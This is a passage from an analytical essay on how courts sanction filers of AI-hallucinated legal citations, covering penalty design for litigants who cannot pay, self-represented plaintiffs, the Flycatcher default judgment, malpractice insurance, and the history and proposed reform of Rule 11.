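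Several actual reductions are hard to defend on this basis. The lawyer in *Doiban* got at least $6,500 off, partly for his detailed explanation and new office procedures. Yet the opposing lawyer had emailed him about the fakes in April 2025, and he did nothing until the judges questioned him in person seven months later. The court also noted that he had answered its questions before *Ringo* set the penalty amounts. That is a better reason, because amounts that had not yet been set could not have influenced him. Rule 11's safe harbour is even more generous, because a lawyer who withdraws the paper in time avoids the opponent's motion altogether.

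Across courts, more candid lawyers do not consistently receive smaller penalties either. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a Wyoming case in which eight of nine cited cases did not exist, the judge counted the drafting lawyer's honesty in his favour but fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case, according to Vaquill. Hersh was evasive but paid $500 less. In *Medical Buyer Group v. Pence*, the lead lawyer took the blame and received a public admonishment and liability for the other side's fees, but no fine (Self, 2025). A lawyer reading these decisions would struggle to predict how much an admission would reduce the penalty.

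Large penalties for evasion also have to be collected. By June 2026 Brigandi had not paid his $15,500 fine, and Clarke ordered him to explain why he should not be held in contempt. Paul's opponents told the Florida court that he had missed a 90-day deadline to pay $36,663 of the fees, according to Law360's *Byoplanet International, LLC v. Knecht* (2025).

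## People who cannot pay

Brigandi and Paul may have been unwilling to pay rather than unable. But many people who file false citations are judgment-proof, meaning that they have too few assets to pay the penalty or damages a court could order. Even a moderate fine is more than they own, so raising it has no effect on them.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how being unable to pay affects the care people take. If *x* is the cost of care, *q*(*x*) the chance of harm given that care, and *h* the harm, the best level of care for society minimises *x* + *q*(*x*)*h*. A person whose assets *y* are smaller than *h* can lose only *y*, so they minimise *x* + *q*(*x*)*y* and take too little care. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000.

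Suppose a $500 precaution would cut the chance of that accident from 2% to 1%. It prevents $1,000 of expected harm, so it is worth taking. But it saves the person with $30,000 only $300 on average, so they skip it.

That calculation assumes strict liability. Under a negligence rule, someone who takes the precaution owes nothing if the accident still happens, so taking it removes the whole 2% risk of losing $30,000. That is worth $600, which is more than the precaution costs, so the person takes it. In this example, strict liability produces the right amount of care only from people with more than $50,000, and negligence does so only from people with more than $25,000.

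This is a further reason not to punish honest misreadings of real cases. A person without legal training may read an opinion carefully and still misunderstand it. If a court would fine them anyway, they gain little by reading it.

### How imperfect detection makes it worse

Shavell's model assumes that nobody escapes detection. When some people do, the penalty has to rise to *h*/*p*, the harm divided by the probability of a penalty, and many more people cannot pay it. Someone with $8,000 can pay in full for a $5,000 harm. But if only one false citation in four leads to a penalty, the right penalty is $20,000, and the court can collect at most $8,000. The expected penalty is therefore at most $2,000, or 40% of the harm.

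The table applies this to the 20-citation brief drafted with GPT-5.1, which has a 74% chance of containing a false citation. The court is assumed to charge *h*/*p* or everything the person owns, whichever is less. A full check of this brief is worth $3,700 to society.

| Person's assets | Most a check is worth to them, 25% detection | Most a check is worth to them, 75% detection |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $93 | $278 |
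| $2,000 | $370 | $1,110 |
| $8,000 | $1,480 | $3,700 |
| $20,000 | $3,700 | $3,700 |

If courts catch 25% of false citations, a person with $2,000 will not pay $500 for a check, however large the fine. Catching more false citations or lowering the price of a check to $50 would change that. Becker's rare, enormous fines are therefore least useful against people with little money.

### Litigants without lawyers

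People who represent themselves are the largest group in the American data, at about 60% in two separate counts. Vaquill counted 885 entries for them and 587 involving lawyers in Charlotin's database on 12 October 2026. An updated version of *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports figures from April 2026, with 803 self-represented litigants and 509 lawyers among 1,345 incidents.

Plaintiffs without lawyers are bringing a fast-growing share of federal civil cases. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) examined about 2.8 million cases filed in fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. These plaintiffs brought 11.33% of cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.94% after it, reaching 22.30% in the last quarter studied. The share had been almost flat for years and then climbed steadily, which would fit the gradual adoption of a new tool, but the study cannot show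 that AI caused the increase.

Not all people who represent themselves in court are poor. Federal courts waive the filing fee for plaintiffs who declare under penalty of perjury that they cannot afford it. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% afterwards. Most of those without a waiver could probably pay a fine of a few hundred dollars, though perhaps not one of $20,000. A judge could start with the waiver application to find out what a litigant can afford.

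Checking AI output is harder for these litigants than for lawyers. They often lack access to commercial databases, and their AI systems may make more errors. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people who describe a problem vaguely, or start from a popular misconception about the law, probably get more hallucinations. It suggests that the model will most likely accept the mistaken premise and build on it. This is plausible, but the argument is not based on a measured difference between lawyers and other users.

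AI helps people get into court, but it is less clear that it helps them win. Cohen-Sasson flagged complaints whose style resembled AI writing, with even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and many of the words chatbots favour, and compared them with unflagged ones. All had been filed since ChatGPT's release, in civil rights cases and cases under various other statutes, and none was written on a court's standard form. The flagged complaints had a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words, against 4.40 in the others. Yet among finished cases, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the rest. Few plaintiffs in either group won a judgment, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

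Perhaps AI adds citations but not the facts a complaint needs. It may also let people file weak cases they would once have dropped, especially if a chatbot agrees that the case is strong. The help still has some value, because if more people file and the same share win, more people win, and some people value being heard even if they lose.

The findings weaken the case for tolerating false citations to protect access to the courts. A complaint mainly has to state facts that amount to a legal claim, so a plaintiff who cannot check case citations can usually leave them out. Leaving them out is harder in a later brief, when the other side has cited cases that need an answer.

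### Warnings, costs and restrictions

Courts have mostly let self-represented litigants off with a warning. Charlotin's entries dated 24 April to 8 May 2025 include ten such litigants, eight of whom received warnings. A ninth, a Quebec landlord who had used ChatGPT to translate the civil code and got the meaning wrong, received only advice to find reliable legal help. The tenth, Simpson in British Columbia, had to pay 500 Canadian dollars. Of the seven cases involving lawyers in the same two weeks, three ended in payments, one in a year's suspension from a Florida federal court and one in a disciplinary referral. Oregon's $500 fine for a plaintiff without a lawyer suggests that some courts have since become stricter.

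A warning is a sensible response to someone who did not know that AI invents cases, because it corrects the mistake with almost no burden on anyone. But if a first offence always brings just a warning, courts penalise only repeat offenders. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79.4% of the AI-flagged complaints came from plaintiffs who had not appeared in the sample before. Many of them may never bring another case, so a penalty that starts with the second lawsuit would miss them. If court forms carried the warning instead, courts could fairly charge a small sum for the first false citation.

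Leniency towards one person without a lawyer can also be unfair to another. The owner of the company Simpson sued was representing it himself, and he wasted time looking for cases that did not exist. The tribunal accepted that Simpson had not known the cases were fake but found she had been reckless about their accuracy. Sawicki reports that in the Connecticut case that ended in a $500 fine for a lawyer, the judge was concerned that the fake authorities could have misled a self-represented opponent.

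Striking a false paper from the record removes any advantage it gave, and works even on people with no money. But if the court allows a corrected version, the filer loses only the work put into the first one, which may be a few minutes with a chatbot. A court can also require someone who keeps filing abusive papers to get permission before filing again. This protects future opponents from the cost of replying, but a judge or clerk has to read each request, so the requirement suits the few people who persist after a warning. A milder order could require the person to attach a copy of every case they cite.

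Dismissal can take a poor plaintiff's only valuable asset, the claim itself. But the size of this penalty does not depend on the harm the plaintiff caused. Suppose two plaintiffs each cite one invented case and cause $5,000 of harm. Dismissal costs the first $30,000 on average if that plaintiff had a 60% chance of winning $50,000, but it costs the second nothing if the judge would have rejected that claim anyway. Dismissal therefore deters people with good claims far more than people with bad ones. For a plaintiff with a good claim, a court could instead deduct a fine from any award.

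### A solo lawyer and a $39,000 order

Lawyers in small practices can also struggle to pay for research and penalties. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026) describes Steven Feldman as a solo practitioner. He represented Affable Avenue, one of many businesses that Flycatcher Toys had sued for trademark infringement. In February 2026, Judge Failla explained in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* how Feldman's filings lost the case for his client.

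In June 2025 Feldman filed a brief that cited at least 13 non-existent cases. Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, found them, though the New York State Bar Association credits the plaintiffs' lawyers. Feldman told MacMull that he could not verify some citations because he had given up a research subscription that cost too much. He then asked MacMull to check a corrected draft, and MacMull refused.

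When Failla ordered Feldman to explain the brief, he invoked the scribes of ancient Assyria in his reply. He also argued that he had behaved better than the lawyers in *Mata*, but the words he quoted from that ruling came from an article about it. In August he submitted another brief with an invented citation. At a hearing he admitted that he had not fully checked the citations in the first brief. Instead, he had run it through AI programs in three rounds of review.

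The cost of databases explains only part of this. After Feldman lost his subscription, checking took longer but was still possible. He knew that a bar association library offered public access to Westlaw and Lexis, but he said he "didn't have the time" to go.

Failla struck the papers of Feldman's client, entered a default judgment against the client and allowed MacMull to apply for legal fees. In October 2026 a New York federal judge who had imposed case-ending sanctions over false AI citations ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed the citations. The judge noted that the sanctioned lawyer had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect the money directly, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The summary names neither the lawyer nor the case, but the details match Feldman's case.

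A penalty deters less if courts order it but do not collect it. If offenders pay half of what they owe, an order for $39,000 deters about as well as a guaranteed payment of $19,500. The *p* in *h*/*p* should therefore be the chance that the offender actually pays. Fee awards are especially weak here because the opponent has to collect the money, which may take more hours of work. Courts can reduce the problem by adding the cost of collection to the award.

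It also matters why someone has not paid. "Runaround" suggests reluctance more than poverty, and a court can hold a person in contempt for refusing to pay money they have. Contempt is no use against someone who has no money, but a practising lawyer in that position could still lose their licence.

### When the client pays for the lawyer's mistake

Because of the default judgment, Affable can no longer contest its liability, and the court will set the damages later. Failla weighed five factors: whether the lawyer acted in bad faith, how much he harmed others, whether his misconduct was part of a pattern, whether and when he corrected it, and whether he was likely to repeat it. None of these factors concerns whether the client took part. She also cited *Link v. Wabash Railroad*, a 1962 Supreme Court decision under which a lawyer's acts and omissions bind the client.

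That rule has some justification, because the client, not the other side, chose the lawyer. Bearing the consequences also gives clients a reason to choose carefully. But people hire lawyers because they cannot do legal work themselves, and few clients can tell whether a lawyer has opened the cases cited in a brief.

The client's likely remedy is to sue the lawyer for malpractice, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) points out. To win, a client usually has to prove that a careful lawyer would have got a better result. Even a client who wins bears the whole loss if the lawyer has neither assets nor insurance. Yet a judge is most tempted to end the case when the lawyer has no money, because fines have already failed.

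Courts in Failla's circuit must consider lesser sanctions before ending a case. One of the precedents she quoted allows dismissal only when the judge is "sure of the impotence of lesser sanctions". She concluded that no lesser sanction would work, because Feldman had continued after several warnings. Removing him and giving Affable time to find another lawyer would also have stopped his filings, but with more delay for everyone else.

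Ending the case is fairer when the client helped to cause the problem (there was evidence of this in *Couvrette*) or kept the lawyer after learning of it. A court's warnings normally reach the client only through the lawyer who is in trouble, but the court can make sure the client learns of the problem. In *Benjamin v. Costco*, a lawyer asked an AI tool to add case law to a brief and filed it with five invented cases. The judge fined her $1,000 and ordered her to give her client a copy of the decision, according to Charlotin. A judge who did this after the first false brief would give the client a chance to change lawyers.

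### Insurance

Compulsory insurance is a standard answer when people cannot pay for the harm they cause. People with few assets have little reason to buy cover voluntarily, because much of the premium pays for losses they would never bear. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover would spend 70% of the premium on such losses. Most American states do not require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance.

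*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows when such requirements make people more careful. Without insurance, someone with $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm expects to lose $1,000, although the expected harm is $10,000. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, which is closer to the expected harm. If the insurer can see how careful they are and charges accordingly, cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves them $500 in premiums, compared with $100 in expected losses if they were uninsured.

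If the insurer cannot see how careful people are, insurance makes them less careful. They lose less when something goes wrong, and paying the premium leaves them with less money to lose. A policy that paid court fines would weaken the fines' deterrent effect in the same way.

Shavell noted in 1986 that insurers can observe a safety device more easily than they can observe behaviour. A malpractice insurer can ask whether a firm subscribes to a case-law database or has a written AI policy, but a firm could have both without anyone reading the cases. Feldman could have truthfully described a three-round review process, all of it run by AI. Since court filings are usually public, an insurer could instead check the citations in a random sample of a firm's recent briefs and set the premium based on the result.

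An insurer can also exclude claims that arise from the use of AI. A lawyer with assets then has more to lose and more reason to check the AI's work. A lawyer without assets is in the same position as the uninsured person in Shavell's model, and the client may have nobody to collect from. A blanket exclusion also treats lawyers who check everything the same as those who don't, which encourages lawyers to avoid AI or deny having used it.

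Such an exclusion would also be hard to apply, because courts often do not establish which tool, if any, produced an error. By Vaquill's count, the database lists the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. A large deductible seems a better way to keep lawyers careful. The insurer compensates the client in full and then recovers the first part of the loss from the lawyer, although this too works only if the lawyer can pay.

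### Conditions on filing

Another remedy is to let people take part in an activity only if they have enough assets to pay for the harm they might cause. In litigation, this could mean a deposit. Shavell shows that the best requirement is always lower than the full harm, because a stricter one shuts out people whose activity is worth more than the harm it risks. Even a modest deposit would work badly in the courts. At Claude Opus 5.5's 0.2% error rate, an unchecked brief creates about $200 of expected harm, but a $5,000 deposit to cover the possible harm would keep out many of the people whose filing fees federal courts waive.

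Setting conditions that a court filing must meet avoids the problem of filers who cannot pay. A penalty for skipping a check can be much smaller than one for a false citation, and a court that refuses a filing has no money to collect. Demir reports that Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to state that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. But people can sign without checking, so this will not stop someone who trusts the chatbot or has nothing to lose.

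A link to each cited case in a public database is harder to supply without looking up the case. Canada could require such links fairly easily because, according to Liu and colleagues, its free database, CanLII, is generally complete for cases decided after 2001. In the United States, where free databases have more gaps, the same rule would reject some genuine citations unless courts also accepted a copy from a library. Publishing more American case law for free would make the rule fairer and checking cheaper for everyone, including people who cannot pay a fine.

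## What Rule 11 showed before and after AI

Rule 11, which is meant to make lawyers in American federal courts check their filings, dates from 1938, long before lawyers could delegate research to AI. Its drafters made the sanctions for careless filing much tougher in 1983, then milder in 1993. Researchers studied the tougher version closely, so it offers evidence on what lawyers do when courts punish them for not doing their research.

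### Three versions of the rule

The 1938 rule required whoever signed a pleading, such as a complaint, to certify that there was "good ground" to support it. Rodriguez explains that courts punished only subjective bad faith, so a lawyer who had done no research but sincerely believed in the claim was safe from sanctions. Sanctions were very rare. *Local Legal Culture and the Control of Litigation* (Kritzer and Zemans, 1993) gives a count of only 19 reported cases from 1938 to 1976 in which anyone asked for them, and judges imposed them in three.

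The 1983 version of Rule 11 introduced a duty to make a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law, judged by an objective standard. It also required judges to sanction every violation they found. In the official notes, reprinted in *Rules of Civil Procedure*, the drafting committee said that the old rule had not deterred abuses and that judges had been reluctant to use it. Much of that reluctance then disappeared, and judges imposed sanctions in 379 reported cases between 1983 and 1989.

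The 1993 version, still in force with only wording changes, made sanctions optional again and added the 21-day safe harbour. The committee wrote that the purpose of sanctions was "to deter rather than to compensate", so fines normally go to the court, not the opponent. The revision also widened the duty, so a lawyer who keeps pressing an argument after learning that it has no merit now breaks the rule, even if the argument seemed sound when first filed.

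| | 1938 to 1983 | 1983 to 1993 | Since 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of fault | Subjective bad faith | Objective reasonableness | Objective on an opponent's motion; courts disagree when the judge acts alone |
| If the judge finds a violation | May strike the paper | Must impose a sanction | May impose a sanction |
| Protection for withdrawing the paper | None | None | 21 days after an opponent serves a motion |
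| Who usually receives the money | Rarely any to receive | The opponent | The court |

### Fights over sanctions

In 1990 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, began to study how the 1983 version of Rule 11 was working. For *Rule 11* (1991), Wiggins, Willging and colleagues surveyed all federal trial judges, analysed the opinions published from 1984 to 1989 and examined court files in five districts. The Center's *Special issue on Rule 11* (1991) summarises the results. Of 55,328 cases filed in the five districts, 980 involved a request or order for Rule 11 sanctions. The researchers expected the share to reach 2% to 3% once the unfinished cases had ended.

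Opposing parties started about 95% of these disputes, and judges started the rest. Opponents had a financial motive, because 70% to 93% of sanctions orders, depending on the district, made the offender pay the other side. This incentive produced many accusations, but judges imposed sanctions in only 20% to 31% of their rulings.

Critics complained about this "satellite litigation", disputes over sanctions that have little to do with who should win the case. The Center could not measure its cost directly, but found that the accused filed written replies to about two thirds or more of the requests, and that written opinions devoted an average of only one to three pages to the subject. Of the 452 judges who answered the question, 72% thought the rule's benefits justified the time it took them, though they were not the ones paying lawyers to answer the failed requests.

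The median payment to an opponent was modest, ranging from $1,000 in one district to $3,776 in another. Prices have more than doubled since then, so the $3,000 median for lawyers in AI cases is near the bottom of that range in real terms.

Mandatory sanctions failed to make the penalty predictable. One judge in Arizona imposed sanctions in none of their rulings, and another did so in 57%. A judge who disliked sanctions could avoid them by never finding a violation. Appeals courts also disagreed with trial judges fairly often, upholding 108 orders imposing sanctions and reversing 69 in published opinions. In about 13 of the reversals, the appeals court decided that the supposedly baseless claim was right. These figures probably overstate the error rate, because courts are more likely to publish a reversal. Even so, they show that judges sometimes punish people who did nothing wrong when applying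 an objective standard to legal arguments, whose weakness is much harder to judge than whether a case was invented.

The study also suggests that counts of AI cases can mislead if they rely on published opinions. The five districts published only 66 opinions on Rule 11 from 1983 to 1989, although the researchers found 769 rulings in a shorter period. Ten districts produced 58% of the country's published opinions on the rule. Legal databases now include many unpublished rulings, so the gap is presumably smaller today.

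### Whether lawyers took more care

Most of the judges in the Center's survey thought the 1983 rule was moderately effective at deterring groundless papers, but they found other methods more effective. Their opinion is weak evidence of whether the rule made lawyers more careful, because judges see the brief and not the research behind it, and most of those surveyed considered groundless litigation only a small problem.

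A survey of lawyers is more useful because lawyers know what they did. In spring 1991 Kritzer, Zemans and Lawrence Marshall sent questionnaires to 4,496 lawyers in 11 federal districts, and almost 75% replied. Tobias (1994), in *Some Realism About Empiricism*, called the study the most comprehensive ever made of the rule, although the essay is mainly a critique of how the three researchers used their data. Kritzer and Zemans later analysed the 2,421 lawyers whose federal practice was confined to one of the districts.

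In the previous 12 months, 7.7% of these lawyers had worked on a case in which a judge imposed Rule 11 sanctions on someone. But 29.7% had changed how they handled a case because they worried about sanctions, even though neither the opponent nor the judge had mentioned the rule. The rule therefore had a general deterrent effect, even on many lawyers who had no recent contact with sanctions.

The change did not necessarily mean greater care. The question's examples of a response included doing extra research, dropping a claim, not filing a document and suing in a state court instead. A lawyer who took the same unresearched claim to a state court would have answered yes, and the combined figure does not distinguish that lawyer from one who did more research.

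Another survey answer points to too much deterrence. Of the lawyers, 18.3% said that, primarily because of Rule 11, they had turned away a client, advised someone to drop a lawsuit that had some merit, or advised a client to settle a case that would be hard to defend. Some of those cases may not have belonged in court, but the survey's wording, "some merit", suggests that others did.

Lawyers in districts with more sanctions were more likely to have changed how they handled a case. In Northern Illinois, 11.5% of lawyers had worked on a sanctioned case and 39.5% had changed how they handled one. In Montana, the figures were 3.7% and 22.5%. Across all 11 districts, the correlation between the two percentages was about 0.63. This is consistent with visible sanctions having a deterrent effect, but 11 districts is a small sample, and big-city lawyers may differ from rural ones in ways that affect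 both figures.

None of this research compared the quality of briefs before and after a change in the rule. Both rewrites took effect in every federal court at once, so no federal court stayed under the old rule for comparison. Researchers could still check the citations in a sample of briefs from 1980, 1988 and 1996. Until someone does, the evidence that penalties changed lawyers' behaviour is much stronger than the evidence that they made lawyers check their work.

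### Civil rights cases

The most serious criticism of the 1983 rule was that it discouraged people from bringing civil rights claims, which often ask courts to extend the law. The Center's figures for the five districts support part of this criticism.

| District | Contract cases with Rule 11 activity | Civil rights cases with Rule 11 activity | Rulings that sanctioned civil rights plaintiffs with lawyers, or the lawyers | Rulings that sanctioned anyone else |
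|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 3.4% | 6.9% | 7% | 28% |
| District of Columbia | 3.5% | 3.6% | 12% | 22% |
| Northern Georgia | 2.6% | 5.6% | 17% | 28% |
| Eastern Michigan | 2.4% | 6.3% | 26% | 32% |
| Western Texas | 3.4% | 6.7% | 23% | 33% |

In four of the five districts, disputes over sanctions arose about twice as often in civil rights cases as in contract cases. Yet judges were less likely to sanction civil rights plaintiffs who had lawyers than to sanction other people. The Center concluded that the rule had not been applied disproportionately to these plaintiffs. But answering an accusation is costly even when the judge imposes no sanction, and a plaintiff's lawyer who expects to be accused may decline the case.

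In the five districts, Willging read the files of every civil rights case that had led to sanctions. The most common reason for the sanctions was inadequate legal research. One argument that Willging found more persuasive than most came from a Georgia subcontractor that had cut its bid by $208,000 after hearing that another firm would fill the contract's quota for minority-owned businesses. The other firm then stopped qualifying, the contractor asked the subcontractor to fill the quota after all, and the subcontractor sued for the $208,000. The judge called the claim baseless and ordered a payment of $15,000. A lawyer reading that decision could reasonably become more cautious about unusual claims, however thoroughly they had researched them.

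In theory, a court can discourage weak lawsuits without discouraging strong ones. The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Daniel Rubinfeld showed in 1996 that a penalty for losing plaintiffs can do this if the law also raises the award for winners. Suppose a lawsuit costs $10,000 to bring and a winner receives $100,000. A plaintiff with a 15% chance of winning expects to gain $5,000 and sues. If losers must pay $20,000 and winners receive $110,000, that plaintiff expects to lose $10,500 and does not sue. A plaintiff with a 70% chance expects to gain $61,000, up from $60,000.

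The higher award is necessary because losing is weak evidence that a claim was bad. Even the strong plaintiff in this example loses 30% of the time. Careful lawyers almost never file invented citations, so courts can punish those citations without this adjustment. Punishing errors of interpretation raises the problem that Polinsky and Rubinfeld studied, because careful lawyers make them too.

### From opponents to judges

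In 2024 the legal scholar Jessica Gunder doubted that the 1993 version of Rule 11 could deal with AI errors. As Rodriguez summarises her argument, the rule excludes discovery papers, makes sanctions procedurally difficult and lets offenders avoid them through the safe harbour. Gunder expected courts to punish filers for fictitious output only if they knew it was false or were deliberately indifferent to obvious facts.

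By late 2025, Rodriguez had found over forty instances of federal courts sanctioning lawyers under Rule 11 for AI hallucinations. Judges mostly acted on their own initiative, ordering lawyers to explain themselves without waiting for a motion. In the 1980s, judges had started only about one in 20 Rule 11 disputes. A judge who acts without a motion avoids the safe harbour but faces other restrictions, because the 1993 committee expected judges to do this only in situations "akin to a contempt of court".

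### Twenty-one days to withdraw

The safe harbour makes sense for an ordinary legal dispute. Under the 1983 version, lawyers sometimes kept pressing a doubtful claim because dropping it looked like an admission that they had broken the rule. The committee wanted them to feel free to drop such claims.

With AI errors, the same protection lets a lawyer file an unchecked brief, leave the opponent to check the citations, and withdraw whatever turns out to be false. The opponent has to prepare and serve a complete, separate motion for sanctions to start the 21 days. If the filer then withdraws the paper, the opponent cannot file the motion or recover the cost of preparing it. The opponent may also have to answer the false brief before the 21 days are over, and in *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers replied after two weeks.

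The safe harbour also lowers the expected penalty. Suppose someone notices one false citation in four, and opponents are the ones who notice half of these. If opponents rely on Rule 11 motions, filers always withdraw in time, and judges never penalize a withdrawn citation, only one false citation in eight leads to a penalty. With a $3,000 fine, the expected penalty per false citation falls from $750 to $375.

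Rodriguez proposes to end the safe harbour for court filings that cite non-existent authorities. The opponent could go straight to the judge with a sworn statement describing the search for the missing cases. Withdrawing the filing would no longer prevent a sanction, but the judge could take the withdrawal into account. Rodriguez bases the proposal partly on deterrence theory, in which the speed of a punishment matters as well as its certainty and severity.

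During the 21 days, the rule only prevents the opponent from filing the sanctions motion, so Rodriguez overstates the case for the proposal by describing the period as working like a "gag" order. The opponent can still point out the fake cases in a reply brief, as Avianca's lawyers did, but gives up the chance to recover fees under Rule 11 by doing so.

Rodriguez's explanatory note describes the draft change as covering fictitious citations, quotations and "other false representations of law", but the proposed text mentions only "non-existent legal authorities". That wording would seem to leave out a real case cited with an invented quotation or a false summary, and those are the errors that remain as AI systems stop inventing cases.

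Removing the 21-day protection altogether would take away a strong reason for filers to correct the record quickly. The protection also shows which filers are stubborn, because they refuse to make the correction, as Stephen Brigandi did in *Couvrette*. A compromise would be to keep the 21 days but make filers pay for the hours their opponents spent on the false citations. Filers would still save money by withdrawing early, but they could no longer have their opponents check their citations for free.

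### Honest carelessness

Every federal court applies the objective standard when an opponent asks for sanctions, but the standard varies by circuit when a judge considers sanctions without such a request. Rodriguez reports that the appeals courts for the First, Third, Fifth, Sixth and Tenth Circuits still apply the objective standard or something close to it. The Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh look for conduct akin to contempt. Only the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, requires subjective bad faith.

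The Second Circuit's requirement comes from *In re Pennie & Edmonds*, a 2003 trademark case. The trial judge had sanctioned a law firm for submitting a client's false affidavit, and two of the three appeals judges reversed. They reasoned that a lawyer whom a judge accuses directly has no safe harbour in which to withdraw a paper, and that without that protection, lawyers would hold back legitimate papers if they risked punishment for an honest mistake. The third judge, Underhill, objected that the rule's text contains no such requirement.

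*United States v. Cohen* shows the requirement's effect in an AI case. David Schwartz, a lawyer for Michael Cohen, filed a motion that cited three fictitious cases. Cohen had supplied them, but Schwartz believed they came from another lawyer with a strong reputation and did not check them. The judge found at most "extreme carelessness" and imposed no sanction. A federal judge in Louisiana, where the objective standard applies, sanctioned a lawyer who had also cited three fake cases. In Virginia, a judge relied on *Cohen* and did not sanction a lawyer, although Second Circuit decisions do not bind courts there.

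A bad-faith standard gives lawyers a reason not to check their citations. A lawyer who never opens the cases can honestly claim to have believed they were real, while one who looks, fails to find a case and files anyway has no defence. The doctrine of conscious avoidance, which Judge Castel used in *Mata*, covers people who avoid checking because they already suspect a problem, but those who suspect nothing still face an expected penalty of zero for carelessness, however large the fine.

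Rodriguez would write the objective standard into the rule for all cases, and also asks the drafting committee to spell out what a reasonable inquiry into AI output involves. At a minimum, the lawyer should confirm that every authority exists and supports the point, and should review the argument for logic, clarity and merit. The 1983 notes left more room for circumstances, such as how much time the lawyer had and whether another lawyer had supplied the material. Time pressure hardly excuses citing a precedent that nobody has opened, though it is a fair excuse for not finding the best one.

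The main objection is that a tougher rule would again discourage lawyers from making bold arguments. Rodriguez replies that advocacy does not require fake law and gives *Mata* as an example. The Second Circuit had never decided whether bankruptcy pauses the Montreal Convention's deadline, so Mata's lawyers could have made a respectable argument from real authorities, but they lost that opportunity by relying on invented ones.

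That reply is convincing for invented cases, but the proposed amendment is much broader. It would apply the objective standard to anything a judge questions, including an ambitious legal theory or a client's affidavit like the one in *Pennie & Edmonds*. It would also give the lawyer no chance to withdraw the questioned material. There is some reason to worry about this, given how often appeals courts reversed sanctions in the 1980s and how many lawyers turned cases away. An amendment limited to invented authorities and quotations would cover the lawyer in *Cohen* without putting lawyers who make unusual arguments at risk of sanctions.

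### Who gets the money

When a judge acts on their own initiative, the 1993 version of Rule 11 allows a fine payable to the court but no award of legal fees to the opponent. The judge cannot impose even the fine if the parties settle, or the plaintiff drops the case, before the judge orders an explanation. Since most federal AI cases now start with a judge's order, an opponent who spent hours looking for fake cases may receive nothing under the rule.

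Some judges have found ways around this. They can award fees under their inherent power or section 1927, although each has its own requirements. In *Seither & Cherry*, a Michigan case, the judge acknowledged that fines should ordinarily go to the court but ordered the lawyer to pay $1,485 to the other side because it was "the party most directly injured".

Rodriguez would allow fee awards regardless of how the proceedings began. The draft would also require a sanction to be "tailored to" what deters instead of "limited to" it, which would loosen the ceiling on amounts. Many judges would probably welcome the change, since 55% of those in a 2005 Federal Judicial Center survey thought that Rule 11 should compensate as well as deter.

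Payments to opponents warrant caution because in the 1980s they coincided with a flood of accusations that mostly failed. Accusations about invented cases should fail less often, because the opponent can search for the case before complaining and the filer can settle the dispute by producing it. A narrow right to fees for exposing invented authorities would therefore reward detection without much of the old litigation over sanctions. Extending that right to every violation, as the draft does, could bring that litigation back.

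The committee's notes already provide that fees should not cover work that an earlier challenge to the groundless claim would have avoided. Under that limit, an opponent who notices a fake citation and stays silent while the bill grows cannot recover fees for the extra hours.

### Discovery papers

Since 1993, Rule 11 has not covered requests, responses or motions about discovery, the stage at which each side obtains documents and testimony from the other. These papers have their own certification rules and sanctions, so Gunder's first objection is more about a complication than a loophole.

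Courts have punished AI errors at this stage anyway. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama case, defence lawyers cited hallucinated cases in two motions about obtaining evidence from a prisoner. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, the judge removed the lawyers from the case and referred the matter to the state bar. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a copyright case, an expert for Anthropic cited an article incorrectly in a dispute over access to the company's data. Anthropic said its own model, Claude, had probably introduced the error while formatting the document. The judge struck the affected part of the expert's report.

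Striking evidence or a false brief works regardless of the offender's wealth. But when a court has to rely on its inherent power, it normally must find bad faith, so a lawyer who was only careless may escape sanction.

### Certificates and disclosure

Courts impose sanctions after the harm has occurred. Rodriguez reports that the legal scholar Raymond Brescia expects sanctions to have some deterrent effect, but thinks that preventing the worst outcomes may also require measures that apply before a paper is filed, such as warnings from judges and orders requiring filers to disclose their use of AI.

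Courts have disagreed about whether such rules are worth having. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed requiring a certificate about AI with every brief. It dropped the idea in June 2024 and reminded lawyers that they were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings. The table compares the Fifth Circuit's approach with others. Its information on federal trial courts comes from Sterne Kessler's review of 2025, and Demir described the Texas and California proposals in October 2026.

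| Court or body | What filers must do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | Certify that they used no generative AI, or that a human checked its text and citations | Proposed in 2023, rejected in 2024 |
| Eastern District of Texas | Review and verify AI-generated content | In force |
| Some judges in the Northern District of California | Disclose the use of generative AI | In force |
| New York state courts | No disclosure; judges may adopt a model rule requiring careful review | In force since June 2026 |
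| Tenth Circuit | Certify that a human verified every authority and quotation | From January 2027 |
| Texas | State that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Proposed |
| State Bar of California | Verify that authorities exist and are accurate, as part of the duty of candour | Proposed |

Disclosure is the weakest of these requirements because it shows who used AI, not who failed to check its output. Rodriguez cites a 2025 survey in which 54% of lawyers at private American firms used generative AI for at least one purpose. If most briefs carry a disclosure, a busy clerk can learn very little from it about which ones to examine.

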